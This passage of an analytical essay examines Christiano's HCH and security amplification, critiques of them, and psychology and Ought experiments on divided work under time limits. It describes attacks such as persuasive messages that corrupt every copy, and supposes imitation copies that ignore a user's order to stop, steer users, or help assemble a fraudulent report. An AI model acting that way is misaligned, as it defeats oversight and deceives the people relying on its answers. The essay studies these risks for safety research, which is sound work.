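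Voting makes a system more reliable but less capable, while dividing tasks makes it more capable but less reliable. The scheme therefore needs the gains from each to outweigh the losses from the other. Suppose one round of voting makes failures a hundred times rarer and one round of division makes them ten times more common. The laboratory can then use two rounds of division for each round of voting without making failures more common overall, and the system becomes more capable if those two rounds add more capability than the vote removes. Christiano thought such a net gain was plausible but far from certain.

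### Inputs that fool every copy

Christiano's second problem, *security amplification*, concerns shared flaws. In *universality and security amplification* he calls an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with the person it is talking to, which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An *attack* is any sequence of messages that makes the agent stop cooperating. A clever argument for sabotaging the project would be an attack even if nobody designed it as one. If ten copies of the same agent read that argument, all ten would become saboteurs.

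He hopes that attacks have to be fairly complicated. If the group always divides a question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, no copy will see one, even when the original question contains it. The group is then harder to attack than any single member, and a group made of such groups may be harder still.

To make this precise, he needs a measure of simplicity. He imagines picking questions at random. Half of the time he picks a random question and then a random subquestion that would come up in answering it. The rest of the time he uses other methods, such as typing random characters or asking about an event in his life. If µ(*Q*) is the probability of ending up with question *Q*, then its complexity is *k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*). With logarithms to base 2, each additional bit of complexity makes a question half as likely.

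Now suppose that every question has *N* subquestions. "When did X happen?" could be part of asking whether X caused the Great Depression, or whether X was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each of these parent questions adds at least 1/(2*N*) of its own probability to the subquestion's. The subquestion is therefore no more complex than any parent that accounts for at most 1/(2*N*) of the combined probability of all the possible parents. For 16 subquestions, the limit is 1 in 32, or five bits. This gives the laboratory a rough standard for narrow context, which is that a reader guessing the larger question behind a subquestion would be right less than once in 32 times.

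Christiano then asks how simple an attack on a careful, well-briefed person might be. One person trying a question every 30 seconds can test about 200,000 a year, and ten people can test two million. If they look for weak points instead of choosing questions at random, he expects them to find attacks between ten and a thousand times as often. He therefore thinks a team could check the equivalent of 100 million random questions, and he would feel fairly safe if the system never needed anything more complex. He would feel quite unsafe at 10³⁰, and he doesn't know where between those two figures the system would become unsafe.

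In bits, those numbers are about 27 and 100. By a common estimate, ordinary English carries around one bit per letter, so a single line of freely chosen text is already beyond the range that the team could check. A laboratory therefore can't get this kind of assurance merely by keeping its questions down to a page. A long document isn't dangerous just for being long, though, because the measure depends on how carefully somebody would have to select the text. Christiano says that his definition can't be the right one and expects someone to find a better one.

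### Meta-execution and three test cases

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for dividing a question so finely that no copy sees the whole input. A copy receives a short message in which pointers replace most of the content. She decides what should happen next, and she can open a pointer, pass it on unopened, or ask another copy about its contents. Ought notes that pointers let a worker handle material far too large to read, such as a book or a list of a million items.

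Christiano tests the idea on three kinds of weakness. In the simplest case, an agent fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", and doesn't know this about itself. Under meta-execution it would receive only "the sentence with this list of words", with the list behind a pointer. A different copy reads each word and answers questions about it. Other copies work out that the sentence denies something, and that what it denies is an activity, without any copy reading the three words together. The phrase could still turn up by accident in another copy's message. The copies therefore vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't be sure of making any of them write a particular unusual phrase, and chance appearances are left to voting.

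This doesn't help against an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because somebody eventually has to judge it. Christiano suggests judging it more abstractly. A copy considers how to answer "does conclusion X follow from premises A and B?" while all three stay behind pointers, instead of reading the premises and consulting her intuition. Other copies carry out the steps, and she then judges from a record of them whether the process should have persuaded anyone. An argument that works through flattery or fear should look bad in such a record.

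A sufficiently good attack might survive this process. It would convince the reader, the record of how it convinced her would look sound, so would the record of how she checked that record, and so on. Christiano admits that such an argument would defeat the method however many times the group repeated the process. But he finds it hard to think of an example, and wonders whether an argument that passes every one of those checks is really a bad one.

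His last case is a broken intuition. A person makes some judgements in a few seconds and can't explain them any further, so they can't be divided. Most may be right, but a thought experiment about torture and simulated minds might make her panic and give an irrational answer. An attacker would try to make the whole result depend on that one answer. The group can't examine how she reached it, but it can change the argument around it, for example by asking the question in a different form or checking the answer against her other judgements. This protects reasonably well against an intuition that fails only under one wording, but much less well if she gets a whole subject wrong.

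Christiano presented all of this as informal. In a note he later added to his proposal, he wrote that he still considered the general approach plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own.

Dividing the question also makes the group less capable. *Universality and security amplification* illustrates this with translation, an example Christiano credits to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals. A fluent speaker has learned from thousands of sentences and can often translate a new one only by looking at all of it, so the translation gets worse if no copy may see the whole sentence. After enough rounds of division, the group may not know French at all, and the best it can do is advise consulting a dictionary. Christiano would accept this and let the group learn such skills from the outside world, including from human experts, but attacks also come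 from the outside world.

A researcher's sense that a result looks wrong is probably harder to divide into small steps than arithmetic is, and more like translation in this respect. She can sense a problem when she sees the whole graph, but may not be able to say which part of it made her suspicious. If so, dividing the task into the smallest pieces removes some of the judgement that led the laboratory to imitate her.

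### Good members and bad bureaucracies

Many critics doubt that well-behaved members make a well-behaved group. They see HCH as a giant bureaucracy, and bureaucracies full of decent people often do things that none of them would choose. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that an agent's good intentions apply only to things it understands. He refers to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. The man couldn't use the room to order the food he likes, and Yudkowsky thinks the small agents in Christiano's system would have just as little influence over the large system's goals.

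Christiano replies that he never claimed a system is aligned because its neurons are. He thinks bad aims result from specific kinds of optimisation, so the question is whether a tree of well-meaning copies would contain any such optimisation. He names two ways it could.

One risk is selection among messages. A copy far down the tree might ignore its question and write back that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. In the tree with ten levels, if one call in a million produced such a message, there would be about 1,100 of them. Most would not get far. If each copy has a one in ten chance of passing a message on, a message from the bottom has a one in a billion chance of climbing the nine levels to the top. If the message is so gripping that nine copies in ten pass it on, it reaches the top 39 per cent of the time. The messages that arrive are the ones that spread best, whether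 or not they are true. Even an ordinary moral appeal or flattering theory could spread through copies of a person who is susceptible to it.

Christiano thinks that reliability and security amplification can probably deal with this, because both can be applied to groups as well as individuals, but he finds the subject confusing and says that the tools for analysing it don't exist yet. Judging by the numbers, a laboratory should probably still prefer shallow trees and standard answer forms. Standard forms help because a copy that may return only a number and an error margin can't include an urgent message.

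The other danger can arise without any persuasion. A copy asks, "What does the user want?", gets a description of her values, and then asks, "What behaviour would be best according to those values?" Each question is sensible, but together they produce a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values, even when she tells it to stop. Christiano accepts that good sense won't prevent this, because the person the laboratory imitates would have to know which combinations of questions are dangerous. That knowledge depends on theoretical progress that Christiano expected but didn't have.

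Defenders of HCH sometimes reply that real bureaucracies fail because their members want promotion or larger budgets, while copies of one person share her goals. Shared goals remove one cause of failure, but others remain. Even when people trust each other completely, it takes detailed work to find out how much of a colleague's time and resources an action will use, and companies often find it easier to set a price for them. A copy that asks for a figure may not know that finding it will use up a helper's whole budget, and the helper may not know that a rough guess would do.

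There is also little formal theory to settle the dispute. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* points out that nobody has a model of agents with limited computing power under which a scheme like HCH would work, so nobody can derive a guarantee. The arguments for and against a well-behaved tree both rest mainly on examples.

### A good person with vast resources

Even a tree that works perfectly does what the researcher would do if she could think for millions of years, which may differ from what she does in her office. If she has never manipulated anyone, that may be because she never had much to gain by it. Suppose she is asked for the capital of France but has worked out that answering "42" would save the world and that any other answer would doom it. A decent person would answer "42", and so would a faithful tree of her copies. More realistically, the copies may decide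 that their users have asked the wrong question and answer a better one, or present the facts in a way meant to steer them.

The argument for trusting the tree was that it imitates the researcher, who would not keep working on second-rate questions just because she was told to. That argument therefore doesn't support using the tree as an obedient research assistant, even if the laboratory needs nothing more. If the laboratory restricts the tree to answers that address the question, her copies will still want what they wanted before, and may look for permitted answers that have the same effect as the forbidden ones.

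A better reply is that the tree of calls can be kept small. Ten thousand one-hour calls amount to about five years of one person's working time. That is enough for a serious piece of research, but a team of five does as much in a year, and people have plenty of experience with how such teams behave. Most of the copies would also lack the information needed to act on larger ambitions. The objection still applies fully to the ideal HCH, and to any laboratory that keeps adding levels to its tree because smaller trees behaved well.

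### Who chooses the subquestions

Narrow context gives the least protection at the top of the tree. The copy there sees the entire question and decides what to ask and how to interpret the answers. If she wanted the deception test to pass, she could avoid asking about other explanations, and this would work even if every copy below answered honestly. As Ought observes, a mistake at the top makes the whole answer wrong. She can reduce her responsibility by delegating almost everything, but then she has to delegate well.

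A divided project can go wrong even when each worker does her best with what she sees and no step looks like a mistake, because nobody sees the whole. Ought discusses a command that turns the entire tree of questions and answers into an object that workers can examine. This could reveal that two branches used different definitions of "deceptive". But the examiners must then either see a great deal of the project, which gives up narrow context, or divide the examination too, which creates the same difficulty one level up.

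Ought also suggests keeping every piece of work open to revision. Different workers make small improvements to a question, its subquestions or its answer, and the system flags everything that depended on the old version for review. No single copy then controls how the task is divided, which helps against an occasional bad copy but not against a bias that all the copies share.

People could also check the top of the tree themselves. If every copy above the bottom level asks ten subquestions and there are four levels below the top, the tree has 11,111 calls, 10,000 of which answer questions directly. The top three levels contain only 111 calls. A human team could read all of those in a few days and see how the project was divided into a thousand parts. The team would still have to judge whether an important question was missing, which is harder than checking the questions that were asked. Voting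 on how to divide a task is also possible, but votes help least with open-ended choices like this one.

William Saunders argues that focusing on the people in an HCH tree misses much of what makes it safe. He imagines a worker called Bob, hired online to answer short questions and ask others. Bob means well, reasons as people do, and writes messages in plain language that others can read. Saunders thinks these traits are an incomplete argument for safety, because a large system of Bobs might still hand control to some dangerous process, deliberately or by accident.

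He then replaces Bob with a very large table. A team of safety researchers writes down 100 million possible questions and specifies, for each one, which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers. Any safety now has to come from the rules in the table and the team's reasons for believing in them, rather than from good character. In the last version, Bob returns because the table is too large to write out, but he works from a manual that the team has written and tested. He mainly applies its strategy to questions that nobody listed in advance.

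This gives up part of what made Christiano's approach attractive. It was supposed to rely on human good sense so that researchers wouldn't have to foresee every problem, but with a table or a manual they would have to again. Saunders partly accepts this, but points out that a person can still recognise a misspelt question and that the team can add a thousand sanity checks to the rules. However, questions short enough to be safe from attack contain little that a thoughtful worker could notice and correct.

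If Saunders is right, a laboratory that divides its research finely needs less evidence about the researcher's character and more about its method of dividing questions. It can gather some of that evidence by giving the same problem to trees with different manuals and comparing the results. Running one tree three times wouldn't be enough, because all three runs would share any error in the manual.

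## Experiments on people: haste, narrow roles and conduct

Short calls and small questions are meant to keep an imitation in circumstances where the researcher would behave well, but they also impose a deadline and a narrow role. Some of the best-known experiments in psychology suggest that people behave worse when they are in a hurry or have only a small part in what is going on. If this is true of the researcher, a faithful imitation of her may behave worse in a one-hour call than she does in her office.

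### Late for a talk on the Good Samaritan

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) report an experiment on haste in which seminary students passed a man slumped in a doorway. They took the idea from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man and a Samaritan stops to help. They suggest that the priest and the Levite may have been in more of a hurry because they were prominent people.

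Sixty-seven students at Princeton Theological Seminary first filled in questionnaires about their religion. Over three days in December 1970, 47 of them came back one at a time to record a talk of three to five minutes, some about the parable and the others about jobs that suit seminary graduates. After each student had read his material, an assistant sent him to another building to make the recording. The assistant told some students that they were late and people had been expecting them a few minutes ago, others that everything was ready and they should go straight over, and the rest that they would probably have to wait a few minutes there.

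The way led through an alley, where a man sat in a doorway with his head down and his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. The man was working for the experimenters, but he didn't know how much of a hurry any student was in. He rated what each one did on a six-point scale:

- 0: did not notice that the man might need help
- 1: noticed, but offered no help
- 2: did not stop, but helped indirectly, for example by telling an assistant
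- 3: stopped and asked if he needed help
- 4: insisted on taking him inside, then left him
- 5: refused to leave him, or insisted on taking him somewhere else, such as for coffee

Darley and Batson left out seven students, four because they had become suspicious and three because of problems with the procedure. Among the other 40, 63 per cent of those with time to spare helped, as did 45 per cent of the middle group and 10 per cent of those who were late. The 63 per cent includes anyone who walked on and told somebody, although Stanford SPARQ, a research centre that summarises such studies, describes it as the share who stopped. The three groups' average scores on the scale were 3.0, 1.8 and 0.7, a difference that was significant at the 5 per cent level (F = 3.56, with 2 and 34 degrees of freedom). Several students on their way to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan stepped over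 the man. Of all the students given that topic, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others, but the difference was not significant.

The percentages and averages together imply small groups of 8, 22 and 10 students, of whom 5, 10 and 1 helped. The middle group was so large because of a mistake in the random assignment. An exact test shows that if haste made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 5 in 8 against 1 in 10 about 4 per cent of the time. If one more of the late students had helped, that figure would be about 14 per cent. The experiment is decent evidence that being late reduces helping, but it is too small to give a good estimate of how much.

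The sample is also too small for the negative results to mean much. Darley and Batson reduced the questionnaires to three measures: religion as a means to other ends, as an end in itself, and as a search for meaning. None predicted who helped, and their correlations with helping were between −0.03 and 0.06. But with 40 people, a correlation must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of personality. The scales also measured kinds of religiosity, which may have little to do with kindness or conscientiousness. The study therefore gives only limited support to philosophers who deny global traits.

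Personality did seem to affect *how* people helped. Among the 16 helpers, students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to refuse to leave, even when the man repeatedly asked them to go. Those who treated religion as a search for meaning were more likely to believe him when he said he only needed to rest. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide in an instant whether to help, largely because of the situation, but that helping involves many decisions, so character has more time to affect what they do. This is little more than a guess, since it rests on 16 people and they proposed it after seeing the data. If it's right, a short call reflects less of the researcher's character than a long one, which limits both the harm from her faults and the benefit of her good judgement.

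Almost all the late students said afterwards that the man might have needed help. Some apparently hadn't realized this while they were in the alley. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had decided to keep going. They had a reason to do so, since the assistant was relying on them to be somewhere. Darley and Batson describe this as conflict rather than callousness, and the experimenters created that conflict by telling the students they were late.

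### Reading the words while someone else gives the shocks

In the standard version of Milgram's experiment, a volunteer tests another man's memory of word pairs and gives him what appears to be a stronger electric shock after each mistake, up to 450 volts. The other man is an actor in the next room and receives no shocks. In the first version Milgram published, in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. In another version, where volunteers could hear the man cry out, 25 of 40 did.

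Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* also describes a variation in which the volunteer only administered the word test while somebody else gave the shocks. This time, 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest shock level. They excused themselves by saying the man at the switch was responsible.

Milgram ran more than twenty variations of his obedience experiment, most with only 40 volunteers. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of them, covering 740 volunteers, to see which features of the situation affected obedience.

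| What was different | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Volunteer reads the words, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Standard version, with cries from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the victim's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow volunteers (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
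| Volunteer chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

Having an indirect role still predicted obedience after Haslam and colleagues controlled for the 13 other features they had coded (p = 0.001). But only one variation had this feature, so something else about that variation may explain part of the result. They also point out that many volunteers doubted the set-up and that the experimenter often departed from his script. Volunteers who suspected the shocks were fake may have found it especially easy to agree to read a list of words.

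Milgram drew a much broader conclusion. He thought that division of labour leaves people seeing only a small part of a situation, so they depend on someone else for direction and nobody has to face the consequences of the whole. This combines two different problems. A person may know what is happening but feel that someone else is responsible, or may not know what is happening. The volunteers who read out the words could hear the cries and understood what a wrong answer led to, whereas a model call with narrow context may lack that information.

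Adding people can partly make up for a weak sense of responsibility if any one of them can stop the work. In the standard version, 15 of 40 volunteers (37.5 per cent) refused to finish, compared with 3 of 40 (7.5 per cent) in the indirect role. If six people in the indirect role decided independently, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.925⁶, or about 37 per cent, almost the same as for one person in the standard version. Copies of one researcher would be less independent than six different people. If the copies don't know what their work is for, adding more of them doesn't help, because none has any reason to refuse.

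People are also more likely to refuse when they see others refuse. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, 36 of the 40 real volunteers stopped too. In a tree of separate calls to an AI system, one copy's refusal doesn't reach the other copies unless the laboratory arranges it.

### Does time pressure make people lie?

A laboratory mostly needs its imitation researcher to report findings honestly, whereas Darley and Batson measured helping and Milgram measured obedience. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, tested whether people lie more when they have to answer quickly. They gave 76 students a die under a paper cup with a small hole in the top, so that only the student could see the result. Each student rolled at least three times and reported the first roll, for a chance to win 10 shekels (about $2.50) per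 point. The experimenters could not tell whether any one student had lied, but honest reports should average about 3.5. Students with no time limit reported an average of 3.87, and those with 20 seconds reported an average of 4.56.

In a second experiment, 74 students each rolled only once, so they couldn't half-persuade themselves that reporting a higher number from a later roll wasn't really lying. Without a time limit, the average reported roll was 3.42, with no sign of cheating. With an eight-second limit, it was 4.38. To check that haste wasn't just making people forget their rolls, Shalvi and colleagues paid 26 other students to remember the number under the same limits, and 25 got it right. They concluded that people's first impulse is to serve themselves and that honesty takes time.

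Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) argued the reverse in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*. Shalvi's group replied in *Honesty requires time* that the critics had changed too much for a fair comparison, including the die and the number of decisions. The group added that even in the critics' data, lying appeared only at the beginning of the experiment.

In a more damaging direct replication, Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) registered their plan, repeated the single-roll experiment with 428 people, and found that time pressure did not increase cheating. Their data were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. Because they had tested people in large groups, unlike the original experimenters, they tried again with 297 people in small groups and got the same result. FORRT's *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, an entry in an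 online atlas of replications, lists the replication as a failure.

Other researchers have found that haste makes people *more* honest. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) had 1,297 people play a game in which one player can deceive another. Those who had to decide quickly lied less than those who had to wait before deciding.

Shalvi and Rand, who had published opposite results, then worked together on a meta-analysis. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) combined 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. Only 14 used time pressure. The others made people rely on intuition in different ways, such as tiring them out or giving them a long number to memorise. Köbis and colleagues thought that the effect of intuition might depend on whom the lie hurts. Relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46 per cent when the victim was abstract, such as a research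 budget. At that rate, if a quarter of people would lie after thinking it over, about a third would lie on impulse. Intuition made no significant difference when the victim was a particular person, such as another player.

This would reconcile the die-rolling results with the deception game, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 16 of the 73 experiments had a concrete victim, and the difference between the two kinds of experiment just missed significance (p = 0.052). Results also varied widely. For experiments with an abstract victim, the range that should contain 95 per cent of true effects runs from less than half the odds of lying to about five times the odds. Among the seven most precise experiments, intuition increased lying to abstract victims and reduced lying to concrete ones, but Capraro and his collaborators had run all four with concrete victims. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026)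 tested the explanation directly in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, with 764 people and a plan registered in advance, and found no significant effect of time pressure on cheating.

The evidence conflicts. Two small experiments found more lying under time pressure, three much larger ones found no effect, and the deception game showed less lying. The larger, preregistered experiments deserve more weight, and they make it hard to argue that short deadlines generally make people dishonest. These results provide little evidence about a deadline of an hour, since the limits in Shalvi's experiments were 8 and 20 seconds.

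If Köbis and colleagues are right about victims, narrow context may be a bigger concern than haste. A copy that measures the answers in two files has no information about who will rely on the result, so anyone it harms by misreporting is a highly abstract victim. Cheng's result is a reason not to give this argument much weight.

### A time limit without the hurry

All the students in the seminary experiment had the same short walk and a short talk to give, but the hurried ones also believed that they were late and that somebody was waiting. A laboratory can give an AI system that imitates a researcher an hour without suggesting either, by telling it that an hour is normally plenty, that an unfinished answer is acceptable and that nobody is waiting.

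This has to be true, or at least the imitation must have no reason to doubt it. In Shalvi's single-roll experiment, students without a limit took 10.3 seconds on average, so a limit of eight seconds made many people go faster than they normally would. A limit of 30 seconds would have rushed hardly anyone. The laboratory could run the imitation without a limit on a sample of questions, see how long it takes and set the limit well above that. If most questions take 20 minutes, an hour leaves time to check the answer. If some take three hours, the laboratory should divide them further or allow more time, because the imitation would otherwise have to cut corners on them.

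The wording of the input might matter too. An imitation trained on the researcher's work has presumably learned how she works both when she is running late and when she has time. A heading like "URGENT: needed for this afternoon's meeting" could make it work as she does when she is late, even if the call has as much time as usual.

The laboratory can also let the imitation decline a request. Milgram thought that many of his volunteers stayed because they couldn't stop without seeming rude and arrogant to the experimenter. A standard answer form with a box for "I don't think I should answer this" spares the imitation that embarrassment, if it feels anything like it. But the laboratory can restart the imitation and ask again. If nine copies in ten would refuse a certain request, a laboratory that keeps running new copies until one agrees has about a 90 per cent chance of getting its answer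 within 22 attempts. No copy remembers that the others refused. The right to decline therefore protects against very little unless the laboratory records every refusal and has someone read it before asking again.

Even that depends on the imitation knowing enough to object. Suppose a manager wants the test for deception to look better than it is. One call picks out the 40 trials with the lowest accuracy from a list of 100, a second deletes those 40 from a file, and a third writes a clear summary of the remaining 60. Each request is reasonable on its own, so the researcher's copies carry it out, and the resulting report is fraudulent. The researcher herself would have refused if she had seen all three steps.

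So limiting what a copy knows hampers one with bad intentions, but it also keeps one with good intentions from seeing that a true answer will do damage. This is probably worthwhile if the laboratory trusts the people who set the questions more than it trusts the imitation, but not if those people are the greater danger, because it removes the employees who might have complained.

Telling each call what its answer is for would restore some of that protection. A statement such as "We are removing these trials because the recording equipment failed" gives the imitation something to check, but it might be false, and it also gives a copy with bad intentions the information it needs. The laboratory could instead keep most calls narrow and have a few people review the whole project with the job of objecting. Those people would have to be willing to object. Nearly all of Milgram's volunteers who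 read out the words carried on, even though they could see the whole situation.

### Lapses of care and lapses of honesty

Many of the late seminary students apparently didn't notice that they had a decision to make, while the students who inflated their die rolls knew the right number and reported another. In research, the first failure is a lapse of care, such as overlooking a problem in the data, and the second is a lapse of honesty, such as reporting a result that the researcher knows is wrong.

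A dishonest answer may do more damage than a careless one, because lies tend to bias results in the same direction. If 10,000 copies each measure something with a random careless error of 10 per cent, the error in their average is about 0.1 per cent. If each copy raises its figure by 2 per cent to please whoever asked, the average is 2 per cent too high, however many copies there are. A laboratory can catch some of this by including questions whose answers it already knows. But an imitation can be careless in any call, and it has little to gain from lying in most short ones.

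For short, routine questions, then, lapses of care are probably the bigger problem. The case against haste is also stronger for these lapses, although it rests mainly on 40 students. Many of them would never show up as wrong answers. For example, a copy asked for the average length of the answers in a file might find that half of them are blank. It could report the average correctly and leave out the blanks, since nobody asked about them, much as the man in the doorway had nothing to do with the students' task. Two more copies would give the same figure, so a vote wouldn't reveal the problem.

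A person working on the whole project would be more likely to look into the blanks, because she would know why they mattered. A copy that sees only the file needs some other encouragement to look. Telling it to be careful may not do much, since some people on their way to give a talk on the Good Samaritan stepped over a man who needed help. That experiment was too small, though, to show that such reminders are useless. It would be more practical to add a second question to every call, asking about anything odd in the material, and to leave enough time to answer it.

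## Experiments on people: the quality of divided intellectual work

An imitation can be careful and honest in every call and still produce poor research, because an hour with a small piece of the problem may not be enough for useful work. Ought tested how well people work under even tighter limits. Its experiments are about the closest anyone has come to testing HCH, the tree of copies consulting copies, with real people.

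### Ten minutes per player

In an experiment led by Ben Goldhaber between September and November 2018, Ought had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems usually need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a window for code. After ten minutes that player had to stop, and someone who had seen none of the work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

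One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. The 103 volunteers began 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

Even at 90 minutes a problem, one person could have solved 32 problems in 48 hours, which makes the relay look at least eight times less efficient. But Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably slower this way. It never timed people working alone on the same problems, and some of the volunteers couldn't have solved them alone anyway. The 48 hours, or 288 ten-minute turns, were also divided among 40 problems. One problem took 41 turns, so the other 39 got a little over an hour each on average. Some relays probably failed because nobody continued them.

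The players were also new to the game. Ought noticed that people needed several attempts before they focused on leaving the problem in better shape for the next player instead of getting as far as possible themselves. Some relays still went well. Players solved a problem called Prize Strings by quickly building on one another's work, and on another problem their answer was off by only 0.00000001.

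In the 41-player relay, players had to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress in almost seven hours, but one line of their program wrongly recorded the first digit of each number as missing, and the bug was still there when the last player stopped. The program had become so complicated that the bug was hard to find in ten minutes.

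A simple test would probably have exposed the mistake. Only one ten-digit number meets the conditions, 9876543210, because the reverse order would start with a zero. It contains each digit once, so a program that overlooks the first digit should reject it and report that there are no such numbers. A player could have run this test without understanding the rest of the code. Ought later listed tests of this kind among the strategies that seemed helpful.

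It also found that players couldn't be confident in code they had inherited from strangers. Copies of one researcher might trust one another's code more. That would save time, but it could also let a bug like this one go unnoticed.

### Reading questions in pieces

The relay players could organise their work however they liked. Around the same time, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with software called Mosaic, which required participants to organise their work as a tree of questions and subquestions. Each session had seven to ten participants from the AI company OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. They mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person saw one part of the tree at a time, usually for 90 seconds.

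A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided, or 6 to 24 times as long. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

Ought's ninety-second time limit forced people to divide the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the questions harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about instead limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters in each direction. A laboratory could limit an imitation's text in the same way, which would keep its context narrow without giving it a reason to hurry.

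### Checking an argument one step at a time

Checking an argument should be easier to divide than solving a problem, because somebody has already found the steps. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested this with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." She was at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true or false. She then argued for it, whether or not it was true, and a second expert chose quotations that counted against it.

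Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations, and each judge saw only one step. Some judges rated how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotations, and others rated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. None of them read the review.

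At least four judges rated each step, and Ought combined the ratings with a weakest-link rule, counting a claim as true only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. The main analysis covers 49 trees, with an average of 4.2 steps each at depth 2.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
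| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

(The counts for the first two rows add up to 51 because they include two more trees.)

At depth 2 the method let through only one false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. A laboratory might accept that trade-off if a false result would do much more harm than a missed one, and Ought also cared most about keeping false claims out. But rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the method's 0.69 is a modest gain.

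It may also be too flattering. To turn several ratings into one verdict, Ought had to choose a percentile and a threshold. If four judges rate a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for instance, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, and the step passes if that is above the threshold. Ought chose both numbers after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Different choices give quite different results for the depth-2 trees:

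| Percentile | Threshold | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.55 | 0.60 |

With the last setting, the judges did no better than the people in the first table who had seen no evidence and scored 0.55. The results depend so much on the setting because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. I would expect a new set of reviews to score lower than 0.69, since nobody could fit the two numbers to those reviews in advance.

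Ought lists further reasons for caution. Its employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text to read than judges at depth 1. Despite these advantages, the data don't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1.

The weakest-link rule rejects more true claims as trees grow. Suppose judges pass a good step 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. A true claim with four steps then passes 66 per cent of the time, but one with 20 steps passes only 12 per cent of the time. Relaxing the standard for each step lets more true claims pass, but it also lets more bad steps through. Judgments of each step therefore have to be more reliable in larger trees, which is possible only if steps become easier to judge as they get smaller.

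### What a quotation leaves out

One of the false claims was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The case for it used two quotations from the review, which called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who saw only these quotations would reasonably think the activists were teenagers. But anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer was complaining about immature adults in their twenties. One of the characters, for example, is a college graduate.

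The second expert knew this but couldn't show it, because she could answer only with short quotations and the evidence about the characters' ages was scattered across a review perhaps 5,000 characters long. Ought describes the general pattern as a claim that looks more than 60 per cent likely given the quotation but less than 10 per cent likely given the whole text. Reading the rest of the text therefore lowers the odds of the claim by a factor of more than 13.

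Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them showed that he was excited about the *politics*, and what he admired was the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert couldn't demonstrate it by quoting the text. Ought found eight false claims that passed partly because judges had overlooked missing evidence.

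Dividing the text can also hide the truth. One review has a paragraph describing a series of indignities the main character suffers, including a stranger spoiling the plot of her book. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, but a reader couldn't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence.

The same mistakes could occur in the laboratory's study of deception. A call given only the sentence "the model concealed its reasoning" might count it as deception, even though the log records two pages earlier that the developers told the model to hide its working. Some of these mistakes are easy to fix. Ought suggested letting the second expert make her own claims, such as "these characters are adults", and support them with evidence. This makes the tree bigger, but each judge still has little to read.

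More argument doesn't necessarily help, however. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 16 judges chose between two answers to questions about short stories. They had up to five minutes to look at the story and some relevant quotations. They chose correctly 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments, 72.8 per cent with an argument for each answer, and 72.2 per cent when they also saw a counter-argument to each argument. When the researchers gave the judges a stronger incentive to abstain if they were unsure, the arguments still made no significant difference.

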